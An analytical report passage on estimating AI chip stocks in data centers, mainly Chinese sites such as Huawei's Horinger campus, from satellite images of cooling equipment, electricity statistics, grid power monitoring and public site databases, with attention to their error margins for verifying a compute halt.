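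One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, is the clearest test of the cooling estimate. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model uses these measurements to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every 3 gallons per minute, so the permit implies 211.7 megawatts, which is within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

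The fans' large size limits the effect of measurement errors. If cooling capacity grows with fan area, measuring one of these fans one 30-centimetre pixel too wide or too narrow changes the capacity estimate by about 11 percent. The same error on a fan one metre wide would change its estimated area by half or more, which is presumably why Epoch AI's chiller model relies on the number of fans.

The permit confirms only the cooling capacity. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, the Omaha building has between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power. The number of H100e depends on the chips. At 190 megawatts of IT power, the building would hold about 129,000 H100e if filled with H100s at 1,470 watts each, or about 90,000 at the ratio Epoch AI finds for Huawei's chips at Horinger. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's newest chips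 are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. If so, the building would hold around 226,000 H100e with Nvidia's newest chips.

Satellite images don't show which chips a data center contains. Unless the owner discloses them, Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of what the company was buying about three months before the building opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume two recent generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. This method works best for companies that mostly use one kind of chip. For a Chinese company that buys from Huawei, Cambricon and perhaps smugglers, a megawatt could support very different amounts of compute depending on which chips are installed.

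According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number, type or power use of a data center's chips. Epoch AI's work has since made estimates of power capacity much more credible, but Heim and Pilz's objection still holds for the type of chip.

### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity of only two sites, and its estimates were nearly exact for both. In other cases, it compares the model's results with less direct evidence, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. Those results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value.

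These results may overstate the model's accuracy at new sites, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data after finding larger errors at first. A further analysis gives a more useful measure of error, suggesting that 80 percent of the model's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. For an estimate of 170 megawatts, that range is 121 to 238 megawatts, and the actual value would fall outside it in one case out of five.

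The theoretical error is larger, since product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on operating conditions such as air and water temperature. Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors that large in practice. But FAS reports that its calculations for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

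An analyst can also misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. This mistake was easy to catch because the estimate was implausibly high for a building of that size, but one that raised an estimate by 50 percent could easily go unnoticed.

American permits help catch mistakes in estimates made from satellite images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so data centers normally need an air quality permit, and the application often gives the number and size of the generators. Some applications also include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had figures from six sources for the power of each building. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled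 on 147.

For Chinese sites, analysts can sometimes use official ceremonies, local government notices and company statements, but these seldom list equipment in as much detail as an American permit does. Analysts therefore rely more heavily on the cooling model for these sites and have fewer documents to check it against.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The best-documented Chinese example is Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the campus had 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in operation, about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This is a condensed version of a report that Ben Cottier published on 6 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

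The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, so their shapes reveal little about what they hold. Their roofs differ much more. In the North zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour has no discernible cooling equipment. Four buildings in the South and West zones have many more cooling units. Modern AI servers tend to use over ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and the North zone has little cooling equipment, so Cottier and Bye leave it out. It could still contain some AI chips, but probably not at high density.

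Epoch AI's model estimates 286 megawatts of IT power capacity from the cooling equipment on the other four buildings. *Huawei Horinger*, its database entry for the site, lists only 170 megawatts for August 2026 because Epoch AI makes two adjustments. It first multiplies the capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, which reduces it to about 216 megawatts. It then leaves out one building that had not yet opened. Dividing 81,000 H100e by 286 megawatts therefore underestimates how much compute each megawatt supports.

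The table shows what each building adds, calculated from the running totals in Epoch AI's entry.

| Building | Operating by | Evidence | IT power added | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | Fan motion, later vapor | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | Fan motion, parked cars | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | Fan motion | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (forecast) | Local government notice, plus three months | 46 MW | 23,000 |

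Building 5 has nearly half of the operating capacity, although it looks much like the others from the side. An analyst estimating power from floor area would have missed this.

Moving fan blades appear with coloured fringes because many satellites record the different colours of an image a fraction of a second apart. Vapour is a second sign that evaporative cooling towers are working, although it depends on the weather. On 5 March 2026 Epoch AI saw vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which also had a crane over it. Both buildings had the same weather, so the comparison is stronger evidence that Building 4's towers were not working than the lack of vapour alone would be.

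Building 4 also shows why a finished exterior isn't enough to conclude that a data center is fully operating. In February 2025 it lacked only several cooling towers, and by June most of the paving and landscaping around it was done. Epoch AI found no sign of full operation until 12 May 2026, when some fans were moving and cars were parked in front of the building. FAS considers vehicles weak evidence by themselves, since they show only that staff are probably on site, but together with the moving fans they are reasonable evidence of operation.

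### What the images can't settle at Horinger

The images indicate where the buildings are, how far construction had progressed, how much cooling equipment there was and that some of it was running. They don't show how many racks were full. A fan looks much the same whether the hall below it is a quarter full or full, and FAS notes that analysts can't determine the fan's speed.

Epoch AI's rack occupancy figure of 76 percent is an average for the whole New Area, which has many other tenants. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los* (2026) reports that the area has 62 data center projects at various stages, including facilities for China Mobile and two large banks. Huawei's halls may be fuller or emptier than the average. The estimate of 81,000 H100e would fall to about 53,000 if Huawei had filled half of its racks, and rise to about 101,000 if it had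 filled 95 percent.

The chip type is also an inference. According to Huawei documents, the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which supports the assumption that it is an AI site. To decide which chips those servers contain, Cottier and Bye use Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales and assume that chips go into service four months after they are sold. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. They take the 910C's rating of 0.76 H100e from Huawei's disclosures.

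Horinger therefore can't independently confirm the supply-side count. Cottier and Bye point out that the campus would have used 11 percent of the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which they consider plausible. If the sales estimates are right, enough chips existed to fill the buildings, but that doesn't show that Huawei put them there.

The published 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Error in the cooling model explains only part of its width. If the power estimate has a lognormal error and an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4, it alone would give a 90% interval of about 53,000 to 125,000. Uncertainty about the racks and chips presumably accounts for most of the rest, and widens the interval mainly at the low end.

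Other evidence from the site weakly supports the power estimate. Xataka reports that Epoch AI compared its estimate of 286 megawatts with 304 megawatts from the substation and 230 from the backup generators. If all three figures refer to IT power, they agree fairly well. If the last two refer to the whole facility, they also have to cover cooling and other overhead. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the substation would then support only 217 to 253 megawatts of IT power and the generators 164 to 192, both below the 286 megawatt estimate.

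Official figures provide another check on Epoch AI's estimate. Local authorities claim 146,000 petaflops of AI computing for the whole Horinger New Area, without specifying the number format. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus equals 160,000 petaflops at 8 bits, or about 80,000 at 16 bits. If the authorities count 16-bit operations, Huawei has a little over half of the area's AI compute, which seems reasonable for its flagship site. If they count 8-bit operations, Huawei's campus alone would exceed the area's total, so Epoch AI's estimate, the official figure or both would have to be wrong.

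Forecasts for the site depend still more on reports and assumptions. According to a local government notice from September 2026, Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing, and Epoch AI allows three more months for Huawei to install servers. For Building 6, which was under construction in August, Epoch AI uses a reported capacity of 100,000 accelerator cards, applies the same 76 percent occupancy, and assumes that Huawei will install Ascend 950DTs. This gives a forecast of 141,000 H100e for the campus in early 2028. The images confirm that Building 6 is under construction, but the assumption about which chip it will hold is based on Huawei's plans.

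The estimate is useful for a halt despite these uncertainties. The campus's exact location and owner are known, and three buildings are almost certainly running. But 81,000 H100e is only 3 to 4.5 percent of China's in-country stock, depending on how many chips China has added since ChinaTalk's count for the end of 2025.

### A larger site with weaker evidence

VNET, a Chinese data center operator, has a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, that may hold more compute than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the Ulanqab campus at 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that each building began operating three months after workers finished the structure, and cites no moving fans or vapor as evidence of operation. The images therefore show that four buildings are complete, but not that they are running.

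A three-month rule is reasonable for a company with chips waiting, but it can give the wrong date. At Horinger, an analyst who applied the rule without noticing that Building 4's cooling towers were missing would have dated its opening to May 2025, a year too early.

The two estimates also treat empty racks differently. Epoch AI's entry for the VNET campus mentions no reduction for occupancy. If the 76 percent occupancy from Horinger applied there too, the 123,000 H100e would fall to about 93,000, and most of the apparent gap between the sites would disappear. A smaller inconsistency is that Epoch AI assumes 910Cs at both sites but gets about 557 H100e per megawatt at VNET's campus and about 485 in the Horinger buildings that it fills entirely with 910Cs.

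The chip assumption is weaker for VNET. Huawei probably uses its own chips in its own buildings. For Ulanqab, Epoch AI's entry lists ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips, and both are marked as speculative. ByteDance buys chips from several suppliers. If part of the campus held Nvidia's newest chips, the same cooling equipment could support more than twice as much compute in that part.

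### Looking for heat

Ordinary satellite images record reflected sunlight. Thermal cameras record infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so they could in principle distinguish a running data center from an empty one. FAS suggests that heat from walls, roofs, chillers and substations might be visible in thermal images.

Satellite thermal imaging of data centers is not yet an established method. FAS lists it as a subject for future research and mentions HotSat-2, a satellite that the company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026. Its images have a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. That should be enough to tell large cooling towers apart and possibly to see which buildings are warm, but a small chiller fan would be smaller than a single pixel.

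Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to determine when a data center starts operating and what cooling equipment it has. But someone has to fly the drone near the site, which foreign analysts could seldom do in China.

Even with better thermal images, it would be hard to estimate the number of chips from heat. The images would indicate how much heat a building was giving off at one moment, but the in-country stock includes chips that are switched off or waiting for work. ABC Color reports an estimate by the Chinese technology company Tencent that average use of AI chips in Chinese computing centers was below 30 percent. If that is right, a thermal image could make a full hall look partly empty. Cooling towers also make heat output harder to measure, because much of the heat leaves as water vapor without making the equipment very hot.

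### Buildings the method misses

Some AI data centers, such as Amazon's standard buildings, have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them. Epoch AI says that one of these Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. It expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space, but estimates for the existing buildings will still need another kind of evidence.

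New Chinese designs may cause similar trouble. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, where the energy company Envision has built the first 120 megawatts. Its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, so the campus doesn't need conventional central chiller plants. The heat still has to leave the site, probably through equipment that a satellite can see, but a model based on chillers could undercount it. The mistake at Fairwater shows how much an estimate depends on identifying the equipment correctly.

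Many more buildings are too small for this method. FAS limits its guide to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller data centers often occupy ordinary commercial buildings. At the ratio for Horinger, a 50-megawatt site would hold about 24,000 H100e, or over 30,000 910Cs. A site too small to find reliably could therefore hold more chips than most of the smuggling cases put together. Epoch AI acknowledges that data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

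Empty halls can cause the opposite error, making a country's total too high. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15 and that reports keep citing high vacancy, but it calls the assumption that China's data centers are empty lazy. Images alone can't show whether a data center is empty, because an operator may install the visible cooling and generators months before it gets any chips. In China, chips are often harder to get than power.

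A government or company could also try to hide a site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argues that the massive chillers of a large data center are hard to conceal, which is probably true for commercial sites whose owners want to build quickly and cheaply. An owner who expected inspectors could accept higher costs and split the chips among smaller buildings or put more of the cooling equipment indoors. The published error rates are of little use for judging estimates of such sites, because they come from data centers that were not designed to fool an analyst.

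Finally, satellite images seldom show who uses a data center, and developers that rent computing power, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, often don't disclose which buildings they use. Tom's Hardware reports that the Galaxy campus is for two internet companies but doesn't name them. If a halt covered every AI chip, this might not matter much, because the operator could shut down the whole building. To stop one developer's training run without shutting down its neighbours, officials would need rental contracts or the operator's records.

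## Electricity consumption as a ceiling on compute

A building can have cooling for 100,000 chips on its roof and no chips inside. Its electricity bill would reveal this, because empty racks draw no power. A running chip always draws some, so the electricity that a country's data centers use limits how much compute they can be running:

*maximum running H100e = average load ÷ (PUE × IT power per H100e)*

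The average load is the electricity used in a period divided by the hours in it. Dividing this load by power usage effectiveness (PUE) removes the share that goes to cooling and other overhead.

China's data centers use far less power than their capacity allows. Energy Connects' *Rystad: China's data centre capacity to double* reports that the consultancy Rystad Energy counts 32 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2025. Rystad forecasts that they will consume 289 terawatt-hours (TWh; 1 TWh is a billion kWh) in 2030, more than double the 2025 level. They therefore used less than 145 TWh in 2025, an average load of at most 16.5 GW, or about half their capacity.

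### What the official figure covers

China's National Energy Administration publishes the electricity use of "internet data services". In July 2026 this was 9.9 billion kWh, 40.1 percent more than a year earlier, according to China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026). That is just under 1 percent of all the electricity China used that month, and equals an average load of 13.3 GW over July's 744 hours.

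The load has climbed all year. GMT8 Press, a newsflash site, gives 22.9 billion kWh for the first quarter, an average of 10.6 GW. Xinhua's *China's Power Use Rises as AI, High-tech Industries Drive Demand* (2026) gives 49.4 billion kWh for the first half, which implies an average of 12.1 GW in the second quarter. Cooling takes more power in summer, so the comparison with the previous July is better evidence of new equipment than the rise since January.

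The National Bureau of Statistics of China defines internet data services as big-data processing, cloud storage, cloud computing, blockchain and similar services, and has separate codes for telecoms, internet access, search, games and online platforms. The energy administration uses the same name for its electricity category and presumably the same definition. If so, the category includes electricity used by companies that rent out servers, but electricity that a telecom carrier, bank or game developer uses in its own server halls may be counted under that company's industry.

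Estimates for all Chinese data centers are much higher than the official category's consumption. Xinhua quotes an official as saying that the category's consumption in the first half of 2026 nearly matched that of all of 2024, so it used about 50 TWh in 2024. The International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *Energy demand from AI* projects that Chinese data centers will use 175 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, a 170 percent increase. That implies about 103 TWh in 2024, twice the official category's consumption. Global Neighbours' *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China’s Power Grid* cites 140 TWh from S&P Global and a BloombergNEF forecast that implies about 100 TWh.

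The official category is also growing faster than the IEA's total. If every later month of 2026 matched July, the category would use about 109 TWh that year. Steady growth from 103 TWh to the IEA's 2030 figure would put the total at about 143 TWh in 2026, so the category's share would have risen from half to three-quarters in two years. At 40 percent growth a year, the category would overtake the IEA's total in 2028, which is impossible for a part of that total. Either the IEA's forecast for China is too low, or the category is absorbing data centers that statisticians used to count elsewhere, in which case some of its growth is only reclassification.

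### From gigawatts to chips

How much compute 13.3 GW can power depends mostly on which chips use it. Huawei's campus at Horinger needs about 2.1 kW of IT power per H100e, while servers with Nvidia's H100s need about 1.3 kW. The table also has a row for Nvidia's newest chips, using the SemiAnalysis estimate that they are 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's.

| IT power per H100e | Ceiling at PUE 1.2 | Ceiling at PUE 1.4 |
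|---|---|---|
| 2.1 kW (Huawei, Horinger) | 5.3 million | 4.5 million |
| 1.3 kW (Nvidia H100 servers) | 8.5 million | 7.3 million |
| 0.84 kW (Nvidia's newest chips) | 13.2 million | 11.3 million |

The first two rows give a range of 4.5 to 8.5 million H100e, assuming that the whole load served AI chips at full power. The third row matters little for now because its chips reach China mainly through smuggling. Even if all of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled were as efficient as the chips in that row, the top of the range would rise only from 8.5 to 8.8 million. Large legal sales of efficient chips would raise the ceiling much more.

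A PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 suits new data centers better than old ones. The Chinese average was 1.48 in 2023, according to a digest of Caixin Global's *AI boom puts pressure on China's power grid* (2025). New large sites must reach 1.25, and those in the national computing hubs 1.2, according to Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*. A PUE of 1.5 would lower the bottom of the range to 4.2 million. The lower PUE is the safer assumption for a ceiling because it leaves more power for chips.

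ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100e for the end of 2025 is well below this ceiling, as is the 2.7 million that Huawei's expected production would give by the end of 2026. This only weakly supports either figure, because a count twice as high would also fall below the ceiling at some of the same ratios.

The year's increase is more informative. Electricity use averaged about 9.5 GW in July 2025 and has since grown by 3.8 GW, enough for another 1.3 to 2.4 million H100e. Some of that growth came from ordinary servers, whose electricity use the IEA expects to grow by 9 percent a year worldwide. If ordinary servers made up the entire load in July 2025 and grew at that rate, they accounted for almost 0.9 GW of the increase, leaving enough for 1.0 to 1.9 million H100e.

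The low end of that range is close to what Chinese factories are expected to produce. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei and Cambricon's own target add up to about 1.0 million H100e in 2026. At Horinger's ratio and a PUE of 1.4, running all of these chips would use all of the remaining increase, leaving none for newly smuggled chips. The periods don't match exactly, since many of the chips made in 2026 weren't yet running in July. Still, a claim that China had added 3 million H100e in a year and was running them at full power would be hard to reconcile with the official figures.

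### Ordinary computing and hidden load

The energy administration doesn't report how much of this electricity AI uses, but analysts can calculate what share a given stock of compute would need. Running 1.8 million H100e at full power takes 2.8 to 5.3 GW, or 21 to 40 percent of the July load. For 2.7 million, the share is 32 to 60 percent, which would leave as little as 5.4 GW for the websites, company databases and cloud storage in the category. A stock of 6 million would be impossible at Horinger's ratio because it would need more than the entire load, and with H100s it would need at least 70 percent.

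Electricity consumption sets a much looser ceiling if many chips are idle. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), an engineering review, puts the minimum power draw of an idle AI facility at 20 to 25 percent of its full load. If chips draw 25 percent of full power when idle and are busy 30 percent of the time, the upper limit in Tencent's estimate for Chinese computing centers, their average draw is 47.5 percent. The same electricity could then support about twice as many chips, between 9.5 and 18 million H100e. Chips that are switched off or still in boxes draw no power, so electricity consumption places no limit on their number. They are less urgent for a halt, but someone could plug them in later.

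Misclassified users could have an equally large effect. If data centers outside the category still use as much electricity as those inside it, as the IEA's figure for 2024 suggests, the July load was about 27 GW and the ceiling is 9 to 17 million H100e even with every chip at full power. If some chips are also idle, the ceiling is 19 to 36 million, far above the top of ChinaTalk's range for the in-country stock, which is 3.0 million. The ceiling is useful for checking claims about compute that companies are running in registered data centers, but much less useful for checking claims about hidden or unused chips.

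On-site generation is probably a smaller problem. Grid companies may not meter power that an operator generates and uses on site, but Rystad says that Chinese operators rely mainly on the grid. This could change. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* notes that Inner Mongolia, where Horinger is, encourages operators to pair data centers with renewable power plants. If those plants supply the data centers directly, grid statistics could miss a growing share of the load.

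### From a province to a meter

Figures for a single province or site would narrow the search, but a growth rate can't be converted into a number of chips without a starting level. If a data center's electricity use rises by half in a year, it has added 25 MW if it had been drawing 50 MW, or 50 MW if it had been drawing 100 MW. At Horinger's ratio and a PUE of 1.3, those increases are enough for about 9,000 and 18,000 H100e, respectively.

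The next step is to look for individual customers whose electricity use stays high day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assumes that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW. By the ratios above, the figure would be nearer 16 to 18 MW with cooling, and 25 to 29 MW for the same compute from Huawei's less efficient chips, which would make a site easier to notice.

Even so, a steady load of 10 MW isn't distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, large refrigerated buildings and factories with continuous processes among the other customers whose use hardly varies over the day. Many ordinary data centers are also this size, since the IEA puts traditional ones at 10 to 25 MW. At 100 H100e the load is only about 0.1 MW, and millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone use that much.

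Koopmanschap and Barten judge that utility records would reveal an unconcealed site of 100,000 H100e but would be only partly effective at 10,000. They expect the method to work only partly at 100,000 and to fail at 10,000 if the operator deliberately hides the site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, partly because an operator could split a large site into many small ones. They expect advances in distributed training to let many sites work as one.

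*Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) cites classifiers that distinguish data centers from other buildings by their electricity use with over 85 to 90 percent accuracy. But if 500 of a grid company's 10,000 large customers are data centers, and a classifier is right 90 percent of the time for both kinds of customer, it would flag 450 data centers and 950 other buildings, so about two-thirds of the flagged customers would be false positives. The classifier also can't identify which data centers contain AI chips.

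Wang and colleagues recommend a register that links each data center to its own meter and records its IT power and number of racks. China is well placed to build one because State Grid and Southern Grid run most of its network. But Wang and colleagues report that authorities often leave the grid companies out of early planning, so the companies have to rely on the power demand that operators declare when they apply for a connection. Data centers that share a meter with offices or a campus are even harder to isolate.

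Such a register would be one of the most useful documents for a halt with Chinese cooperation. It would give an address, and the grid company could disconnect the supply without entering the building. Backup generators could still keep the chips running until their fuel ran out. Foreign analysts have no comparable access to customers' meters. They can look for power lines and substations in satellite images, which show how much electricity could reach a site but not how much it uses.

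### The Urals grid

In the 1950s, the CIA used much poorer images in a similar way to estimate the electricity supply to Soviet nuclear plants in the Urals, because a plant's output of bomb material was proportional to the power it consumed. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how the agency made the estimate.

The agency's economists tried to estimate the region's total generation and subtract what towns and ordinary industry used. This method has the same weakness as subtracting ordinary computing from China's data center load, because errors in both large numbers carry over into the small remainder. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had controlled power flows for Boston Edison, tried instead to work out which power lines served each plant.

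In August 1958 Reeves found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of the control room in Sverdlovsk that directed the Urals grid. A diagram on its wall showed the power stations, substations and lines. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the picture cut off part of the board. He recognised one station, the Kama hydroelectric plant, because the arrangement of its lines matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Two other panels had five and eight symbols, the same as the numbers of generators that British visitors had seen at two power stations the year before.

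Reeves filled in the rest from 103 references in Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, about 25 local photographs and a few pictures from spy balloons. A book celebrating forty years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of a line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. He measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant, well short of Sverdlovsk.

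In April 1959 he estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and a detailed study of the images found his estimate only about 10 percent too high. The CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* shows that analysts had wanted such photographs partly to learn how much power and cooling water the plants used.

Reeves's accuracy would be hard to repeat for most data centers. He started with three places that the CIA already knew or suspected were nuclear sites. The Verkh Neyvinsk plant also took roughly a seventh of the power capacity available in the Urals, which a later CIA report, based on satellite photographs, put at about 6,500 MW. A 10 MW server hall on a city's network would not stand out in this way. Reeves's method could also measure a site's power use without revealing its purpose. He found that an unidentified complex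 near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW, but U-2 photographs were needed to show that the complex made and stored nuclear weapons.

Electricity consumption is also a less direct measure of compute than it was of enriched uranium. Whether an analyst assumes Huawei's chips or H100s changes the estimate by about 60 percent, far more than Reeves's error.

### Looking for AI in grid data

Hourly electricity readings reveal little about what a data center is doing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* notes that at this resolution, training looks like a large industrial customer with a fairly constant load. Within each second, however, the whole site's power rises and falls as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results.

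Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for the rhythm that AI training produces in a datacentre's power draw. It caught at least 96 percent of simulated training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs a meter at the site that takes at least two readings a second, so inspectors must already know which site to monitor. They had no measurements from a real facility to test the detector on, and other machinery with a similar cycle can also trigger it.

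Measurements from the wider grid could in principle lead investigators to a site they didn't know about. *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (2026) mentions a case in which investigators traced a 14.7 Hz oscillation in a transmission network to a single data center. The paper's own method uses grid measurements, instead of the operators' data, to detect several data centers whose loads swing together. The paper tested this method on a simulated grid with a model of data center load. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) applies a related idea to the readings that utilities already collect from their equipment.

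These methods work best for sites running large, synchronised training jobs, which are also the easiest to find by other means. Data centers that answer users' requests don't draw power in the same regular rhythm. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centers and power grids together, says their demand on the grid resembles that of commercial or light-industrial customers. China's 1.5 million H20s, which suit this work, are probably spread across many such sites.

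## Databases of data centers and chips, and what they leave out

Satellite images and electricity meters can measure a data center only after someone has found it. Site databases collect these finds and are the closest thing to a public list of locations for someone planning a halt. Their contents depend on what companies, journalists and local officials publish, which is much more in Texas than in Inner Mongolia.

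### How a site enters a database

Epoch AI finds and checks sites using news reports, other firms' databases, social media posts and legal documents. A database from the data firm Aterio led it to the Goodnight data center, and a tax agreement gave more detail. Elon Musk has posted about xAI's Colossus sites on X. Researchers also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across one Amazon site and one Microsoft site nearby.

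Accidents like that happen where researchers are already looking, so they tend to add American sites to a database that is already mostly American. For China, researchers depend more on official notices and press reports, which can describe chips long before they are installed. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. At about 0.5 H100e each, they would total 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Huawei's campus at Horinger. But 160,000 is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the schedule depends on Huawei's output, so a database that listed the site at its planned size would count chips that may not exist yet.

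Epoch AI partly guards against this by listing a planned data center only if construction has started and completion looks likely. Its forecasts therefore seldom reach more than two or three years ahead.

### Epoch AI's two databases

Epoch AI's older database lists clusters (groups of AI chips that work together), while the newer one lists sites. A site can hold several clusters, so adding the two databases together would count some chips twice.

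The older database grew out of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz and colleagues (2025). They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows, and found over 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted the names and chip counts of any clusters on those pages. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which people checked by hand. The researchers also used existing lists such as the TOP500. Where an entry gave only the number of accelerator cores, they divided it by the cores per chip to get the number of chips.

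The resulting database had over 500 clusters, but according to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, it covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total performance in March 2025. Epoch AI has since retired the database and refers users to the newer one.

According to Epoch AI, the newer database had 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of total IT power by 30 November 2026. It mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and prioritizes the largest, with a lower size threshold outside the United States. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 45 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. Its 99 sites can cover more than the older database's 500 clusters did because AI compute is concentrated in a few places. The five largest sites, all American, have about 4.9 million H100e, or roughly 30 percent of the compute in the database.

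Epoch AI gets the world total from its own chip sales data, so its estimate of 45 percent coverage doesn't independently confirm any count of chips. If those data miss some chips, the coverage figure is too high. The database listed 15.8 million H100e in November, so 45 percent coverage implies a world total of 35 million, and the ends of the coverage interval imply 20 and 53 million. Adding sites doesn't raise coverage much while the world total keeps growing. Epoch AI had already reported 44 percent coverage in September, with 86 sites.

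The 2024 cutoff matters particularly for China. Chinese companies bought their A100s, A800s and H800s before the end of 2023, and many of those chips presumably went into data centers that were already running. The three models add up to 216,000 H100e, or 12 percent of ChinaTalk's in-country total, and the database would leave out most of them even if its researchers knew where every data center was.

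### The Chinese entries

Three Chinese sites in the database have published estimates:

| Site | Chips assumed | IT power | H100e, end of 2025 | H100e, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 123,000 |
| Huawei, Horinger | Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 19,000 | 81,000 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Total | | 560 MW | 158,000 | 236,000 |

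At the end of 2025, the three sites held about 9 percent of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated were in China. Their total for August 2026 is 13 percent of that estimate, or 9 percent of the 2.7 million H100e that China would have by the end of 2026 if Huawei produces as many chips as expected. The true share in August was probably between the two. Epoch AI has also studied construction at a Huawei campus in Wuhu, so there may be more to add. Even if further sites doubled the total, three-quarters or more of the stock would still have no publicly known location.

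Coverage is therefore several times lower in China than in the world as a whole. These sites make up 1.5 percent of the compute in the database, whereas China has 5 to 8 percent of the world total implied above. Treating the database's national shares as shares of world compute would understate China's share by a factor of three to five.

The estimate of 32,000 H100e for Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, understates how much the campus matters for a halt. The campus has almost the same electrical power as Horinger, but Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates far less compute because it assumes that the campus uses H20s. At 0.15 H100e per H20, 32,000 H100e is about 213,000 chips, or one in seven of the H20s that Chinese customers bought. H20s suit answering users' requests, and the entry gives the likely owner and location of these chips.

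Half of that total, however, depends on a guess about when the newer buildings began operating. An image from December 2025 showed snow in the fan openings of some chillers on two of them. Warm air would have melted the snow, so those chillers were probably off. Epoch AI nevertheless counts all three newer buildings as operating from January 2026, though it has no image of the site later than the December one.

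Many other data centers are near the ones in the table. In Ulanqab, where VNET has its campus, Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of the data centers, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek have built there too. Alibaba Cloud opened its first project in the city in 2020, before the database's cutoff.

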